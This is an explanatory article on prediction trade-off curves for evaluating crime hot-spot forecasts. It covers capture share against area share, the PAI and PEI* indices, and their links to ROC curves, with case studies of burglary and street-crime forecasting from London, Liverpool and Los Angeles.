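# Prediction trade-off curves for crime hot-spot forecasts: share of crime captured against share of city area

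## What the curve shows and how it is drawn

A prediction trade-off curve is a graph for judging forecasts of where crime will happen. The horizontal axis shows the share of a city's area that a forecast flags as high-risk. The vertical axis shows the share of later crimes that fell inside the flagged area. Enlarging the flagged area can only add crimes or leave the count unchanged, so the curve never falls as it runs from 0% at the left to 100% at the right. Police departments and researchers mostly care how steeply it rises near the left edge, because a department can send extra patrols to only a small part of its city.

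The graph is useful because crime clusters. Criminologists call a small place with far more crime than most of the city a hot spot, whether it is a single intersection or storefront or a few blocks. Chronic hot spots have high crime for years, while temporary ones have a short rise above their usual level. Hot-spot policing sends officers to these places instead of spreading them evenly, so it needs a forecast of where they will be. The forecast can be as simple as a count of last year's robberies on each block, or it can come from a neural network trained on crime reports and emergency calls. Any method that ranks places by risk can be used to draw the curve.

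Crime stays in much the same places from year to year, so a simple map of past crime already gives a steep curve. A model can therefore have a high curve without adding much to that map.

*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) gave the plot its present name, though it cites earlier work that used the same kind of graph. Gerber (2014) had called it a "surveillance plot" in a study of whether Twitter messages help to predict crime in Chicago. *Public decision support for low population density areas* (Kadar, Maculan and Feuerriegel, 2019) kept the older name for its burglary forecasts in the Swiss canton of Aargau. Marketing uses a similar plot, the lift chart. *ROC Curve, Lift Chart and Calibration Plot* (Vuk and Curk, 2006) explains it with the example of an agency that ranks households by how likely they are to buy something and must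 decide how many to send an advertisement.

### From a map to a curve

Analysts begin by laying a grid over the study area, which cuts it into cells, usually small equal squares. Fitzpatrick and colleagues used squares 500 feet on a side, and Gerber used 200 metres. Adepeju, Rosser and Cheng (2016), in *Novel evaluation metrics for sparse spatio-temporal point process hotspot predictions*, chose 250 metres as a reasonable area for a patrol. The analysts also fix a forecast period, such as the next day or the next week. The rest is bookkeeping:

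1. Give every cell a risk score, using only data from before the forecast period, and sort the cells from highest score to lowest.
2. Count the crimes that occurred in each cell during the forecast period.
3. Go down the sorted list, keeping a running total of crimes and a running total of area.
4. Divide the running crime total by all the crimes of the period. This is the capture share, which many papers call the hit rate.
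5. Divide the running area total by the whole study area. This is the area share, or coverage.
6. Plot capture share against area share and join the points.

A spreadsheet is enough to draw the curve, as Wheeler notes in *Plotting Predictive Crime Curves*, because the task only requires sorting, adding and dividing. Each point on the curve corresponds to one cut-off, the share of the city's area at which flagging stops.

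The restriction to past data in step 1 is the most important item on the list. If the scores use crimes from the forecast period, the curve no longer shows how well the model predicts. A model's settings should also be chosen without data from that period. Gerber compared settings on forecasts for February 2013, kept the best ones, and drew the published curves from forecasts for March. If he had tuned and tested on the same month, the curves would have overstated how well the chosen settings predict, because settings can suit a single month by chance.

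The ranking also needs a rule for ties. On a fine grid many cells have no recent crime, so a ranking by past counts ends in a long run of tied cells. Listing the tied cells where crime later occurred first, even by chance, would inflate the curve. Drawing a straight line across the tied stretch avoids this, because ordering the tied cells at random would produce that line on average. Where cells differ in size, for instance because the city boundary trims some of them, the analyst should sort by expected crimes per unit of area, since sorting by expected crimes alone would favor large cells merely for their size.

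One forecast period rarely contains enough crimes to give a steady curve. Adepeju and colleagues tested several methods on each of 100 days in the London borough of Camden. With 20% of the area flagged, their best method for violent crime captured 59.7% of offences on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 percentage points across days. Researchers therefore repeat the procedure many times, moving forward a day or a week and re-ranking the cells each time, and then combine the results.

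There are two ways to combine daily results, and they can give different figures. Gerber pooled the results by adding up the captured crimes over all days for each area share and dividing by the total number of crimes. Adepeju and colleagues, like Kadar and colleagues, averaged the daily percentages. Suppose a forecast captures the only crime on Monday and three of the nine crimes on Tuesday. Pooling gives 4 out of 10, or 40%, while averaging 100% and 33% gives 67%. Pooling weights every crime equally, whereas averaging weights every day equally, so pooling is the more natural choice for measuring the share of a city's crime captured. Daily figures are still useful for comparing two methods on the same days, because the day-by-day differences can go into a paired statistical test, which Adepeju and colleagues recommend over simply comparing two averages.

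### A city of ten cells

In a simple example, a forecast ranks the ten equal-sized cells of a city. Over the following week, the cells contain, in ranked order, 4, 0, 3, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0 crimes. Each of the ten crimes is 10% of the total, and each cell is 10% of the area. The "Best possible" column gives the most crimes that any choice of that many cells could have captured.

| Rank | Later crimes | Area share | Capture share | PAI | Best possible | PEI* |
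|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10% | 40% | 4.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 20% | 40% | 2.00 | 7 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | 70% | 2.33 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1 | 40% | 80% | 2.00 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 80% | 1.60 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1 | 60% | 90% | 1.50 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0 | 70% | 90% | 1.29 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 1.25 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 1.11 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 |

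Suppose the police can cover two cells, an area share of 20%. The two top-ranked cells contain four crimes, so the capture share is 40%. Two cells picked at random would capture 20% on average. The forecast does twice as well as that, and this ratio is the prediction accuracy index, or PAI, which Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig introduced in 2008:

PAI = capture share ÷ area share = (n/N) ÷ (a/A)

Here n is the number of crimes in the flagged area, N is the number in the whole city, a is the size of the flagged area, and A is the size of the city. Rearranging gives (n/a) ÷ (N/A), the density of crime in the flagged area divided by the density across the city. Mohler and Porter (2017) read the index this way in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*. A PAI of 2 means the flagged area had twice the city's average crime density.

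The prediction efficiency index, PEI*, compares a forecast with a perfect one, whereas PAI compares it with chance. A perfect forecast would have flagged the cells with four and three crimes and captured 70% of the crimes. The actual forecast captured four of those seven crimes, so its PEI* at 20% is 4/7, or 0.57. Some papers, including *Burglary in London* (2019), write the same ratio without the asterisk.

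When all cells have the same area, the hindsight maximum is found by selecting the cells with the most crimes. For unequal cells, White and Hunt (2022) show in *Measuring How Relatively “Good” a Hot-spot Map Is* that finding it is a knapsack problem, which involves packing the most value into a limited space. Because their version allows fractions of a cell, a simple procedure solves it exactly. The procedure divides each cell's crimes by its area, sorts the cells from densest to sparsest, and adds them until the area runs out, taking only part of the last one if necessary. They also warn that the selected cells may be too scattered across the city for any department to want to patrol them.

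Repeating the hindsight calculation at every area share gives the hindsight curve, which no forecast's curve can rise above. At any cut-off, PEI* is the height of the forecast's curve divided by the height of the hindsight curve. Forecasts can't be expected to reach the hindsight curve, because chance partly determines where crimes occur in a given week.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot in one number. With straight lines between the points, the AUC is 0.74 for the ten-cell forecast and 0.83 for its hindsight curve. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average. The AUC is the average share of crime captured over all area shares from 0 to 100%. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen crime's cell ranks above a randomly chosen cell, with a tie counting as half.

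### Slopes and baselines

The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right represents flagging areas at random, where 10% of the area captures 10% of the crime on average. PAI equals 1 everywhere along it. A forecast whose curve lies above the diagonal does better than chance, but this is easy to achieve because every city contains ground where some crimes can hardly occur, such as home burglary in the middle of a park. Adepeju and colleagues built a fairer random baseline by drawing only from squares that had ever recorded a crime of the type being forecast. For shoplifting in Camden, this random draw captured 81.6% of offences with 20% of the area flagged, a PAI of about 4, while one of the forecasting methods in the study captured 74.3%. For burglary, which is spread more widely across the borough, the same kind of draw captured only 23.9%.

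The choice of study area has a similar effect. If the ten-cell city also included ten cells of empty woodland, ranked last, the two top cells would still capture 40% of crime but would make up only 10% of the area. PAI would double from 2 to 4, and the area under the curve would rise from 0.74 to 0.87, although the forecast would be no better in the places where crime happens. Kadar and colleagues left forests and other unbuilt land out of their grid for Aargau, which makes their curves lower and more informative. Curves from two cities are hard to compare unless both studies treat empty land the same way.

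The curve's slope over a single cell equals that cell's share of crime divided by its share of area. In the ten-cell city, the third cell has 30% of the crime on 10% of the area, so its slope is 3. This local slope is the cell's yield, which matters to a commander deciding whether to patrol one more place. PAI is the slope of a straight line from the origin to a point on the curve, so it gives the average yield of all the cells flagged up to that point. At 20% of the area, PAI is 2.0, and adding the third cell raises it to 2.33.

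If a forecast ranks cells in the right order, each new cell should add no more crime on average than the one before it. The curve is then concave, with a slope that falls steadily from left to right. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe their curves as rising with diminishing returns. The ten-cell curve has a dent, flat over the second cell and steep over the third, because the forecast ranked an empty cell above one with three crimes. In a single week this could easily be bad luck, but if the dent remains after many weeks are pooled, the forecast is ranking places in the wrong order.

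Even without a better ranking, a department could avoid a persistent dent in the curve by flagging one cell in half of the weeks and three cells in the other half. This uses 20% of the area on average and captures 55% of the crime (halfway between the 40% captured with one cell and the 70% captured with three), while flagging two cells every week captures 40%. Vuk and Curk describe the general method, in which choosing at random between two cut-offs reaches any point on the straight line that joins them.

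Because the curve is concave, the line from the origin to the curve gets flatter as the flagged area grows, so PAI drops even though the forecast is the same. In a typical example from *A Digital Shadow for Modeling, Studying and Preventing Urban Crime* (2025), one configuration of the model had a PAI of 12.41 at 3% of the area and 4.25 at 20%, while the efficiency index barely moved, from 0.93 to 0.97. The corresponding capture shares are about 37% and 85%. Someone who saw only the two PAI values might think the forecast had become much worse.

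So we can infer little about PAI at one area share from PAI at another. *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* (2020) gives an example in which a model that finds only the top hot spot gets a higher PAI than a model that also finds others. The paper proposes a penalised PAI, which divides the capture share by the area share raised to a power α. With α = 0 the result is the capture share, and with α = 1 it is PAI. In the ten-cell city, PAI is much higher for a cut-off at one cell (4.00) than at three (2.33), but with α = 0.5 the penalised PAI is slightly higher at three cells (1.28) than at one (1.26). The weakness of this remedy is that the result depends on the choice of α. *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* (2020) uses a simpler method, plotting PAI over a wide range of area shares. This "PAI curve" contains the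 same information as the trade-off curve, with each height divided by its area share.

Capture share, PAI and PEI* all rank forecasts in the same order when every forecast flags the same amount of ground in the same city and period, because the area share and the hindsight maximum are then the same for all of them. Mohler and Porter point out that PAI and the efficiency index can disagree only if the flagged area can vary.

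### How it relates to the ROC curve

The curve resembles the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard plot for tests that sort cases into positive and negative. Adepeju and colleagues note the resemblance but add that the two curves are not interpreted in exactly the same way. When no cell has more than one crime, the relation between the curves is exact and the derivation is short.

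The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of crime cells, meaning cells in which a crime occurred, that the forecast flagged. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of crime-free cells that it flagged. An ROC curve plots TPR against FPR. If each crime cell has exactly one crime, the share of crime captured equals the TPR, so the ROC curve and the prediction trade-off curve have the same vertical axis.

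Only the horizontal axes differ. The flagged area consists of flagged crime cells and flagged crime-free cells. The former make up p × TPR of the city and the latter (1 − p) × FPR, which gives

area share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The area under the trade-off curve is the integral of TPR over the area share, and it splits in the same way. Integrating TPR over itself from 0 to 1 gives one half. Integrating TPR over FPR gives the area under the ROC curve. Therefore

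area under the trade-off curve = p/2 + (1 − p) × AUC of the ROC curve

Vuk and Curk derive the same formula for the lift chart, except that their vertical axis counts positives, so the result has to be divided by the number of positives. We can check the formula on the ten-cell city by counting every cell with any crime as having exactly one. Five of the ten cells are then positive, so p = 0.5. There are 25 ways to pair a crime cell with a crime-free cell, and the crime cell ranks higher in 18 of them, so the ROC area is 18/25 = 0.72. The formula gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.61, which matches the area computed directly under the redrawn trade-off curve.

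For rare crimes, the area under the trade-off curve is almost the same as the area under the ROC curve. In the Aargau data, p, the share of combinations of cell and day that included a burglary, was only 0.06%. The best trade-off area in the study's main comparison, 0.779, therefore differs from the corresponding ROC area only in the fourth decimal place. The gap is larger for common crimes or long forecast periods. A perfect ranking has an ROC area of 1 but a trade-off area of only 1 − p/2, because even a perfect forecast has to flag the cells where crimes occur. The maximum trade-off area is therefore lower in a busy month than in a quiet one, while the ROC curve does not depend on how common crime is.

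The simple identity fails once cells can hold several crimes. The first cell of the example holds 40% of the crimes but is only one of five crime cells, which is why the full example has an area of 0.74 and the simplified one 0.61. For this case, Wheeler suggests a weighted ROC curve in which cells with more crimes count for more. Police still have a practical reason to keep using the trade-off curve, since its horizontal axis measures all the ground that officers must cover, while the ROC axis measures only the ground where no crime occurred.

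### Curves that cross

If one forecast's curve lies above another's at every area share, it captures more crime however much of the city police can patrol. Often, though, the curves cross. Suppose a second forecast ranks the cells of the ten-cell city so that the numbers of later crimes, in ranked order, are 3, 1, 4, 1, 1 and then zeros. The original forecast captures more crime with one cell flagged (40% to 30%), the two tie at 40% with two cells, and the new one captures more with three (80% to 70%). A department that can patrol one cell should therefore use the original forecast, and one that can patrol three should use the new one. The total area under the curve is larger for the new forecast, 0.79 to 0.74, so choosing by that measure would give the one-cell department the worse forecast.

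With real forecasts, which method captures more crime can depend on the share of area chosen. In one comparison by Kadar and colleagues, logistic regression, a standard statistical model, captured 24.6% of burglaries in the top 5% of the area, against 23.3% for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. At 20% of the area, the random forest captured more, 59.1% to 57.3%, and it also had a slightly larger total area under the curve. The differences are small, but a table with a single cut-off would have hidden the change in ranking. Adepeju and colleagues found something similar for burglary on Chicago's South Side, where the method that was most accurate over most of the range lost its lead at the lowest area shares.

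The lowest area shares matter most to police. Fitzpatrick and colleagues say that a department can effectively patrol 1% to 3% of a city in a hot-spot programme. Gerber also warns that the part of the curve near zero is the most relevant. In his Chicago forecasts, adding Twitter data raised the share of crime captured by at most seven percentage points for both theft and narcotics offences. The largest gain came with 11% of the city under surveillance for narcotics and 30% for theft. The narcotics gain is closer to being usable, but 11% of Chicago is still far more than a hot-spot programme could cover.

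The first 3% of the horizontal axis can contribute at most 0.03 to the total area under the curve, so the total gives almost no weight to performance there. A forecast that captured no crime in its top 3% of the city and all of it just beyond would score about 0.97 but be useless for patrols limited to that 3%. The total can also make a useful gain look trivial. In the main comparison by Kadar and colleagues, the best model scored 0.779 against 0.754 for a standard random forest, but at 5% of the study area it captured 24.6% of burglaries, over a third more than the standard model's 18.1%.

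The usual fix is to measure the partial area under the curve, or pAUC, which stops at a chosen area share. Fitzpatrick and colleagues stop at 1%. The raw values are hard to read because they are so small: the area up to 1% cannot exceed 0.01, and random flagging gives 0.00005. Dividing by the limit gives a more readable number, the average capture share over all patrol budgets up to that limit. In the ten-cell city with a limit of 20%, the original forecast has a partial area of 0.06, or an average capture share of 30%. Its rival has 0.05, or 25%, which reverses the ranking by total area. Raising the limit to 40% puts the rival ahead again, so the limit should be based on how much of the city the department can patrol. A department that knows its budget exactly can skip the average and compare the heights of the curves at that area share.

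## Camden and Islington, 2002–2003: comparing hot-spot maps by a single point

Before whole curves became common, researchers scored a hot-spot map by a single point, and often by only one of its two coordinates. The hit rate, or capture share, doesn't measure how much area the map flags, so a map that marks the whole city as hot has a hit rate of 100%.

Bowers, Johnson and Pease (2004), in *Prospective Hot-Spotting*, accounted for area with the search efficiency rate, the number of crimes per square kilometre of flagged ground. This rate works for comparing maps within one city but misleads across cities. Suppose two cities of 10 and 50 square kilometres each have 100 burglaries, and the area flagged in each contains 20 burglaries per square kilometre. The rates are equal, but the average density is 10 burglaries per square kilometre in the small city and 2 in the large one, so the small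 city's map does twice as well as chance and the large city's does ten times as well. Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, made a similar comparison to argue for using PAI instead.

Bowers and colleagues mainly presented a new kind of burglary map. After a burglary, homes up to 400 metres away run a higher risk for up to two months, probably because the same burglar returns to familiar ground. *Predictive Mapping of Crime by ProMap* (Johnson, Bowers and colleagues, 2009) cites a study of solved burglaries in which 98% of the pairs within 100 metres and a week of each other were committed by the same offender. The new map therefore gives each 50-metre cell a score in which recent and nearby burglaries count most. An ordinary hot-spot map gives an old burglary in its data as much weight as a recent one.

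In the 2004 test, the top 20% of cells on the new map captured more later burglaries than the top 20% on a conventional density map. The new map also beat a map that shaded the top 20% of police beats, though those beats may not cover 20% of the area. Johnson and colleagues later pointed out that the test used one forecast and made no comparison with chance. *Prospective Crime Mapping in Operational Context* (Johnson, Birks and colleagues, 2007) reports that in a pilot in the East Midlands of England, the method, by then called ProMap, identified the locations of 78% of the next seven days' burglaries, against 51% for a conventional map. Both figures are hit rates, so the difference is only meaningful if the two maps flagged similar amounts of ground.

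### Seven maps of two London boroughs

Chainey and colleagues wanted to know which common mapping method best predicts where crime will happen. They used data on 52,844 crimes from 2002 and 2003 in Camden and Islington, two neighbouring London boroughs. The crimes were 22,328 thefts from vehicles, 11,971 residential burglaries, 10,160 street crimes (robberies of personal property and thefts from the person) and 8,385 thefts of vehicles.

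The team picked a date in the middle of the data, mapped the crimes before it, and counted how many later crimes fell in the hot spots. Their main date was 1 January 2003, with a full year of data on either side. Since people's routines are unusual around New Year, they repeated the exercise for 13 March 2003, an ordinary Thursday in term time. For each date, they made maps from ten input windows, ranging from the previous day to the previous twelve months. They tested the maps on ten windows of the same lengths after the date, except that the longest window after 13 March was nine and a half months because the data ended there.

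They compared four methods, two of them with more than one setting, which made seven kinds of map:

- A program called STAC finds dense clusters of crimes and draws an ellipse around each. The team tried search radii of 250 metres, 500 metres and a third value that varied with the data.
- Census maps shade each output area, the smallest census unit in England and Wales, by its number of crimes. An output area has about 125 households.
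- Grid maps do the same for equal squares, here either 250 metres wide or of a size that varied with the data.
- Kernel density estimation (KDE) produces a smooth surface. It scores each small cell, usually 40 to 50 metres wide in this study, by the crimes within a search radius of usually 200 to 250 metres, and nearer crimes count for more.

The ellipses mark hot spots directly, but the other methods give every place a score, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off. The team used their mapping software's default quantile setting, which sorts the scores into five classes of roughly equal size, and treated the top class as hot. They then averaged PAI over crime types and windows.

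| Method | Average PAI, 1 January | Average PAI, 13 March |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipses, 500 m | 1.24 | 1.52 |
| Ellipses, variable radius | 1.69 | 2.03 |
| Ellipses, 250 m | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| Census output areas | 1.91 | 2.38 |
| Grid, 250 m | 2.00 | 2.34 |
| Grid, variable size | 2.06 | 2.63 |
| Kernel density estimation | 2.90 | 3.41 |

KDE had the highest average PAI for all four crime types on both dates. The lowest PAI in the study was 0.82, for 500-metre ellipses used to predict thefts of vehicles in the January test, which is worse than choosing areas at random.

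The team also compared crime types, averaging over the seven kinds of map. In a separate test, they fixed the flagged area at 3% of the two boroughs, made KDE maps from the last three months of 2002, and counted the crimes of January 2003. The last two columns give the results.

| Crime type | Average PAI, 1 January | Average PAI, 13 March | PAI at 3% of area | Crimes captured at 3% of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
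| Residential burglary | 1.56 | 1.59 | 2.77 | 39 of 470 (8%) |
| Theft of vehicles | 1.53 | 2.14 | 3.26 | 30 of 307 (10%) |
| Theft from vehicles | 1.89 | 2.56 | 3.98 | 115 of 962 (12%) |
| Street crime | 3.24 | 3.18 | 6.59 | 91 of 460 (20%) |

Street crime scored much higher than the other crime types on every measure. Chainey and colleagues attribute this to where the opportunities for crime are. Street crime concentrates around shops, bars and markets, which stay where they are, so last year's map still predicts this year's crime. Homes are spread over nearly all of both boroughs, and so are parked cars, because few houses there have garages.

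### Flagged areas of different sizes

PAI usually falls as the flagged area grows, so maps should be compared at the same area share, but the comparison of methods did not keep that share equal. The top fifth of output areas does not cover a fifth of the ground, because an output area has a similar number of households whether it covers a block of flats or the edge of Hampstead Heath. The area that ellipses cover depends on how far the clusters spread. On grids made from short time windows, most squares are tied at zero. The two boroughs had about 17 residential burglaries a day in 2002, so a one-day map has only a handful of squares with any burglary and no clear way to pick out the top fifth.

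The paper gives no area shares for the seven kinds of map, so its tables can't show how much of KDE's lead came from better ranking and how much, if any, came from smaller hot spots. KDE led for every crime type on both dates, but that doesn't settle the question, because a method that regularly flagged less ground would also tend to lead regularly.

A small example shows how badly this can go wrong. Map B ranks places better than map A and captures more crime at every area share:

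| Area share | Map A: capture share | Map A: PAI | Map B: capture share | Map B: PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5.0 | 30% | 6.0 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| 40% | 68% | 1.7 | 78% | 1.95 |

If the default settings shade 5% of the city on map A and 20% on map B, the published PAI values will be 5.0 and 3.0. Map A looks much better, but its curve is lower than map B's everywhere, so a department that chose map A based on these values would capture less crime whatever its patrol budget.

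The same reversal can occur with real forecasts. In their 2009 chapter, Johnson and colleagues tested ProMap again on a five-kilometre square of south Liverpool, with nine weekly forecasts from the autumn of 1997. This time they drew whole trade-off curves, which they called accuracy concentration curves. The median share of cells that had to be flagged to capture 10% of a week's burglaries was 1.3% for ProMap and 2.0% for KDE. To capture half, it was 14.3% for ProMap and 16.8% for KDE. ProMap needed less area at all five capture levels reported. But KDE's PAI is 5.0 at its 2.0% point, while ProMap's is only 3.5 at its 14.3% point, so a study that compared the methods at those two points would have wrongly ranked KDE higher.

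The Liverpool curves also provide a baseline for judging the earlier ProMap results. Random selection that took cells with houses first needed 34.3% of the cells to capture half the burglaries, so ProMap and KDE were both far better than chance, and the gap between them was small by comparison. Ranking police beats by their number of burglaries required 35.4%, about the same as chance. Adding house and road locations to ProMap cut its figure from 14.3% to 12.5%, about as large an improvement as ProMap had made over KDE.

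In London, the 3% test avoided the problem of unequal areas, but the team ran it only for KDE. The finding about crime types is therefore firmer than the finding about methods. With the same area flagged, the street-crime map captured 20% of its crimes and the burglary map 8%. PAI values in this test were also higher than KDE's averages in the January comparison, for example 6.59 against 4.68 for street crime. Chainey and colleagues suggest that the recency of the input data and the choice of test window may explain the difference. A smaller flagged area could also explain it, and the test can't separate these explanations because the windows and the cut-off changed together.

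Reporting the hit rate next to PAI would have shown the problem, since the hit rate divided by PAI is the area share. Chainey and colleagues recommend looking at the two together, but their main tables give only PAI.

### Critics and the recapture rate index

The paper drew two published comments in *Security Journal* within the year. According to Swain, in *A Comparison of Hotspot Mapping for Crime Prediction*, Pezzuchi's *A Brief Commentary on “The Utility of Hotspot Mapping”* (2008) objected that quantile classes do not treat the methods alike, which is close to the problem of unequal areas. Ned Levine, whose CrimeStat software drew the study's ellipses, was surprised that KDE had performed best. KDE spreads high scores into neighbouring cells, which should make its hot spots larger and lower its PAI unless the extra ground holds proportionately more crime. If KDE did flag more ground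 than the other methods, the unequal areas put it at a disadvantage, and its true lead was larger than the tables show. Chainey and colleagues answered both critics in *Response to Pezzuchi* (2008) and *Response to Levine* (2008).

Levine also proposed another measure, the recapture rate index (RRI). It compares the hot spots' share of crime in the test period with their share in the period that produced the map:

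RRI = (n₂/N₂) ÷ (n₁/N₁)

Here n is the number of crimes in the hot spots, N is the number in the whole study area, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the mapping period and the test period. If the hot spots had 40 of 100 robberies last year and 36 of 120 this year, their share fell from 40% to 30% and the RRI is 0.75. The RRI measures how well the concentration of crime on the map lasts. It equals the PAI on the later data divided by the PAI on the data used to make the map, because the flagged area is the same in both periods and cancels out.

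The RRI is useful, but police can't use it to choose between maps. A map that flags the entire city has an RRI of exactly 1, and one that flags areas at random has an RRI of about 1. A good map will often score below 1, because some of its cells had high crime counts partly by chance, and those counts will fall.

Later comparisons have not settled which method is best. Vavra (2015), in *Predictive Policing*, followed the London design with 52,362 offences in Indianapolis and found that grid maps had the highest PAI, ahead of KDE. Robbery was the most predictable of the four crime types there, which fits the London result for street crime. *Exploring Violent and Property Crime Geographically* concludes that police may not need anything as complex as KDE.

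Swain, an instructor at the British army's Royal School of Military Survey, ran 480 experiments on London data and also preferred grids. The best-scoring version counted a square as hot only if the square and its surroundings had significantly more crime than elsewhere, according to a statistical test called Gi*. It scored 17% higher than the next best method on PAI multiplied by a measure much like the RRI. But a significance test doesn't keep the flagged area constant either.

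White and Hunt say PAI is still the dominant measure in practice, even though researchers apply it inconsistently. They cite advice to use several indices in evaluations and list the RRI and PEI* among the alternatives. Adding PEI* would not have fixed the London comparison, because unequal areas also distort PEI*, often in the opposite direction. Suppose that, in the example of maps A and B, the best possible 5% of the city contained half of all crime and the best possible 40% contained all of it. Map B would then have a PEI* of 0.60 at 5% and map A would have 0.68 at 40%, so the worse map would score higher because it flags more area.

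## Los Angeles: a burglary model against hot-spot maps and police analysts

ProMap scores a place by its burglaries of the last two months, so a street with infrequent but steady burglaries can drop down the ranking after a quiet spell. A long-run average, on the other hand, hardly changes after a new burglary. *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2011) combined recent burglaries with long-run rates in a model borrowed from earthquake research.

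### A background rate plus aftershocks

Seismologists divide earthquakes into background events, which occur independently of one another, and aftershocks, which earlier earthquakes trigger. Mohler and colleagues treated burglaries in the same way. Each place has a background rate that reflects its homes and surroundings, and each burglary raises the rate nearby for a while. Statisticians call this a self-exciting point process, since every event makes further events more likely. The formula is

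λ(t, x, y) = ν(t) μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − tₖ, x − xₖ, y − yₖ)

where the sum runs over every burglary k that happened before time t, and

- λ(t, x, y), the intensity, is the expected number of burglaries per unit of time and area at time t and map position (x, y), given all earlier burglaries;
- μ(x, y) is the background rate at that position, which stays constant over time;
- ν(t) raises or lowers the background rate everywhere at once, for example with the season or the day of the week;
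- tₖ, xₖ and yₖ are the time and map coordinates of burglary k;
- g is the triggering function, the extra risk that one burglary adds at a given distance and direction after a given time.

Police records don't show which burglaries triggered others, so the fitting procedure works with probabilities. For example, the background might contribute 0.06 to the intensity at the time and place of a burglary, and two earlier burglaries might contribute 0.03 and 0.01. The total is 0.10, so there is a 60% chance that the burglary was a background event, a 30% chance that the first earlier burglary triggered it and a 10% chance that the second did. The procedure uses these probabilities to randomly assign each burglary either to the background or to an earlier burglary as its trigger. It then re-estimates ν and μ from the background events and g from the gaps in time and space between triggered burglaries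 and their triggers. The new estimates give new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the results settle.

Mohler and colleagues fitted the model to 5,376 residential burglaries from 2004 and 2005 in an 18-kilometre square of the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles. They estimated that 706 of them, or 13%, were triggered and the rest were background events. About 63% of the triggered burglaries were repeat burglaries of the same house. The extra risk extended 50 to 100 metres from the burgled house. It was highest in the first day or two and fell after 7 to 10 days to a lower level that lasted for several hundred days.

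### The 2005 burglary curves

To test the model, the team divided the square into 8,100 cells, each 200 metres wide. For each day of 2005, they ranked the cells using data up to the day before. They then plotted the average daily percentage of burglaries captured against the percentage of cells flagged.

The competitor was the prospective map of Bowers, Johnson and Pease, the forerunner of ProMap. Each burglary within 400 metres of a cell in the last eight weeks adds 1/((1 + t)(1 + d)) to the cell's score, where t is the burglary's age in weeks and d is its distance in half cell widths. A burglary three weeks old and one full cell away counts one twelfth as much as one that has just happened in the cell.

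With 10% of cells flagged, the self-exciting model captured 660 of the year's 2,627 burglaries (25.1%, PAI 2.5) and the prospective map captured 547 (20.8%, PAI 2.1). The model captured about a fifth more burglaries, which is a substantial lead, but 10% of the square is 32 square kilometres, far more than a hot-spot programme could patrol.

The model outperformed the prospective map at every area share plotted. Its relative lead was smallest when few cells were flagged and grew as more were flagged. This makes sense because the map's top-ranked places are close to fresh burglaries, where the map works well. Further down the ranking, a place's usual burglary rate matters most, and eight weeks of data give only a rough estimate of it.

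Mohler and colleagues then repeated the test with settings chosen to capture as many burglaries as possible with 1% to 15% of cells flagged. The best settings for the prospective map were 200 metres and 39 weeks. For the model, they reduced the smoothing distance of the background rate from 300 to 130 metres. The model still captured more burglaries, but its relative lead was now smallest at the larger area shares. The team chose these settings using the same 2005 burglaries they scored, so both curves are probably a little too high. This is unlikely to explain the model's lead, because they tuned two settings for the map and only one for the model.

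The prospective map was designed to follow recent burglaries, but it did best with a 39-week window, which made it close to a plain map of long-run burglary rates. Mohler and colleagues attribute the model's lead in the first test to its background rate, which the prospective map lacks. They plotted no curve for the background rate alone, so their graphs don't show how much the triggering function added.

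### Twenty boxes against an analyst

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) then compared the method with police analysts, in trials with the Los Angeles Police Department and with Kent Police in south-east England. By then the method was a commercial product. Two of the paper's seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts to police (an audit of its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, is discussed later). Three more sat on its board of advisors, and the other two worked for the two police forces.

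The trials used a simpler version of the model, in which a crime raises the risk only in its own box, a square 150 metres wide:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tₙᵢ))

Here μₙ is the background rate of box n, estimated from the last 365 days, and tₙᵢ are the times of earlier crimes in that box. On average, each crime directly triggers θ further crimes, and ω sets how fast the extra risk fades. With illustrative values of θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, a new crime adds 0.02 expected crimes per day, and this extra risk halves in about a week. In a box with a background of 6 crimes a year, the expected rate would rise from 0.016 to 0.036 per day. The box would still rank below one with no recent crime but a background of 15 a year, or 0.041 per day.

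Each day, the model and a crime analyst independently placed 20 boxes per division for each 12-hour shift. The Los Angeles analysts mostly put boxes on clusters of recent crimes. The Kent analyst relied more on where known offenders lived and worked, and spent three to four hours a day on the task. The team compared the forecasts in "silent" tests, in which no officers patrolled the boxes being scored, because patrols that prevented crime there would lower a forecast's capture share.

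| Division | Area share | Captured by model | Captured by analyst | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 1.4 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 1.7 |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.32% | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 2.2 |

The totals differ in Southwest because the team scored each method there on the days when officers were patrolling the other method's boxes. All three differences are statistically significant on a one-tailed test, but the counts are small, so the ratios are rough. If the two counts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.3 to 3.7 in Southwest and 1.0 to 2.1 in Maidstone.

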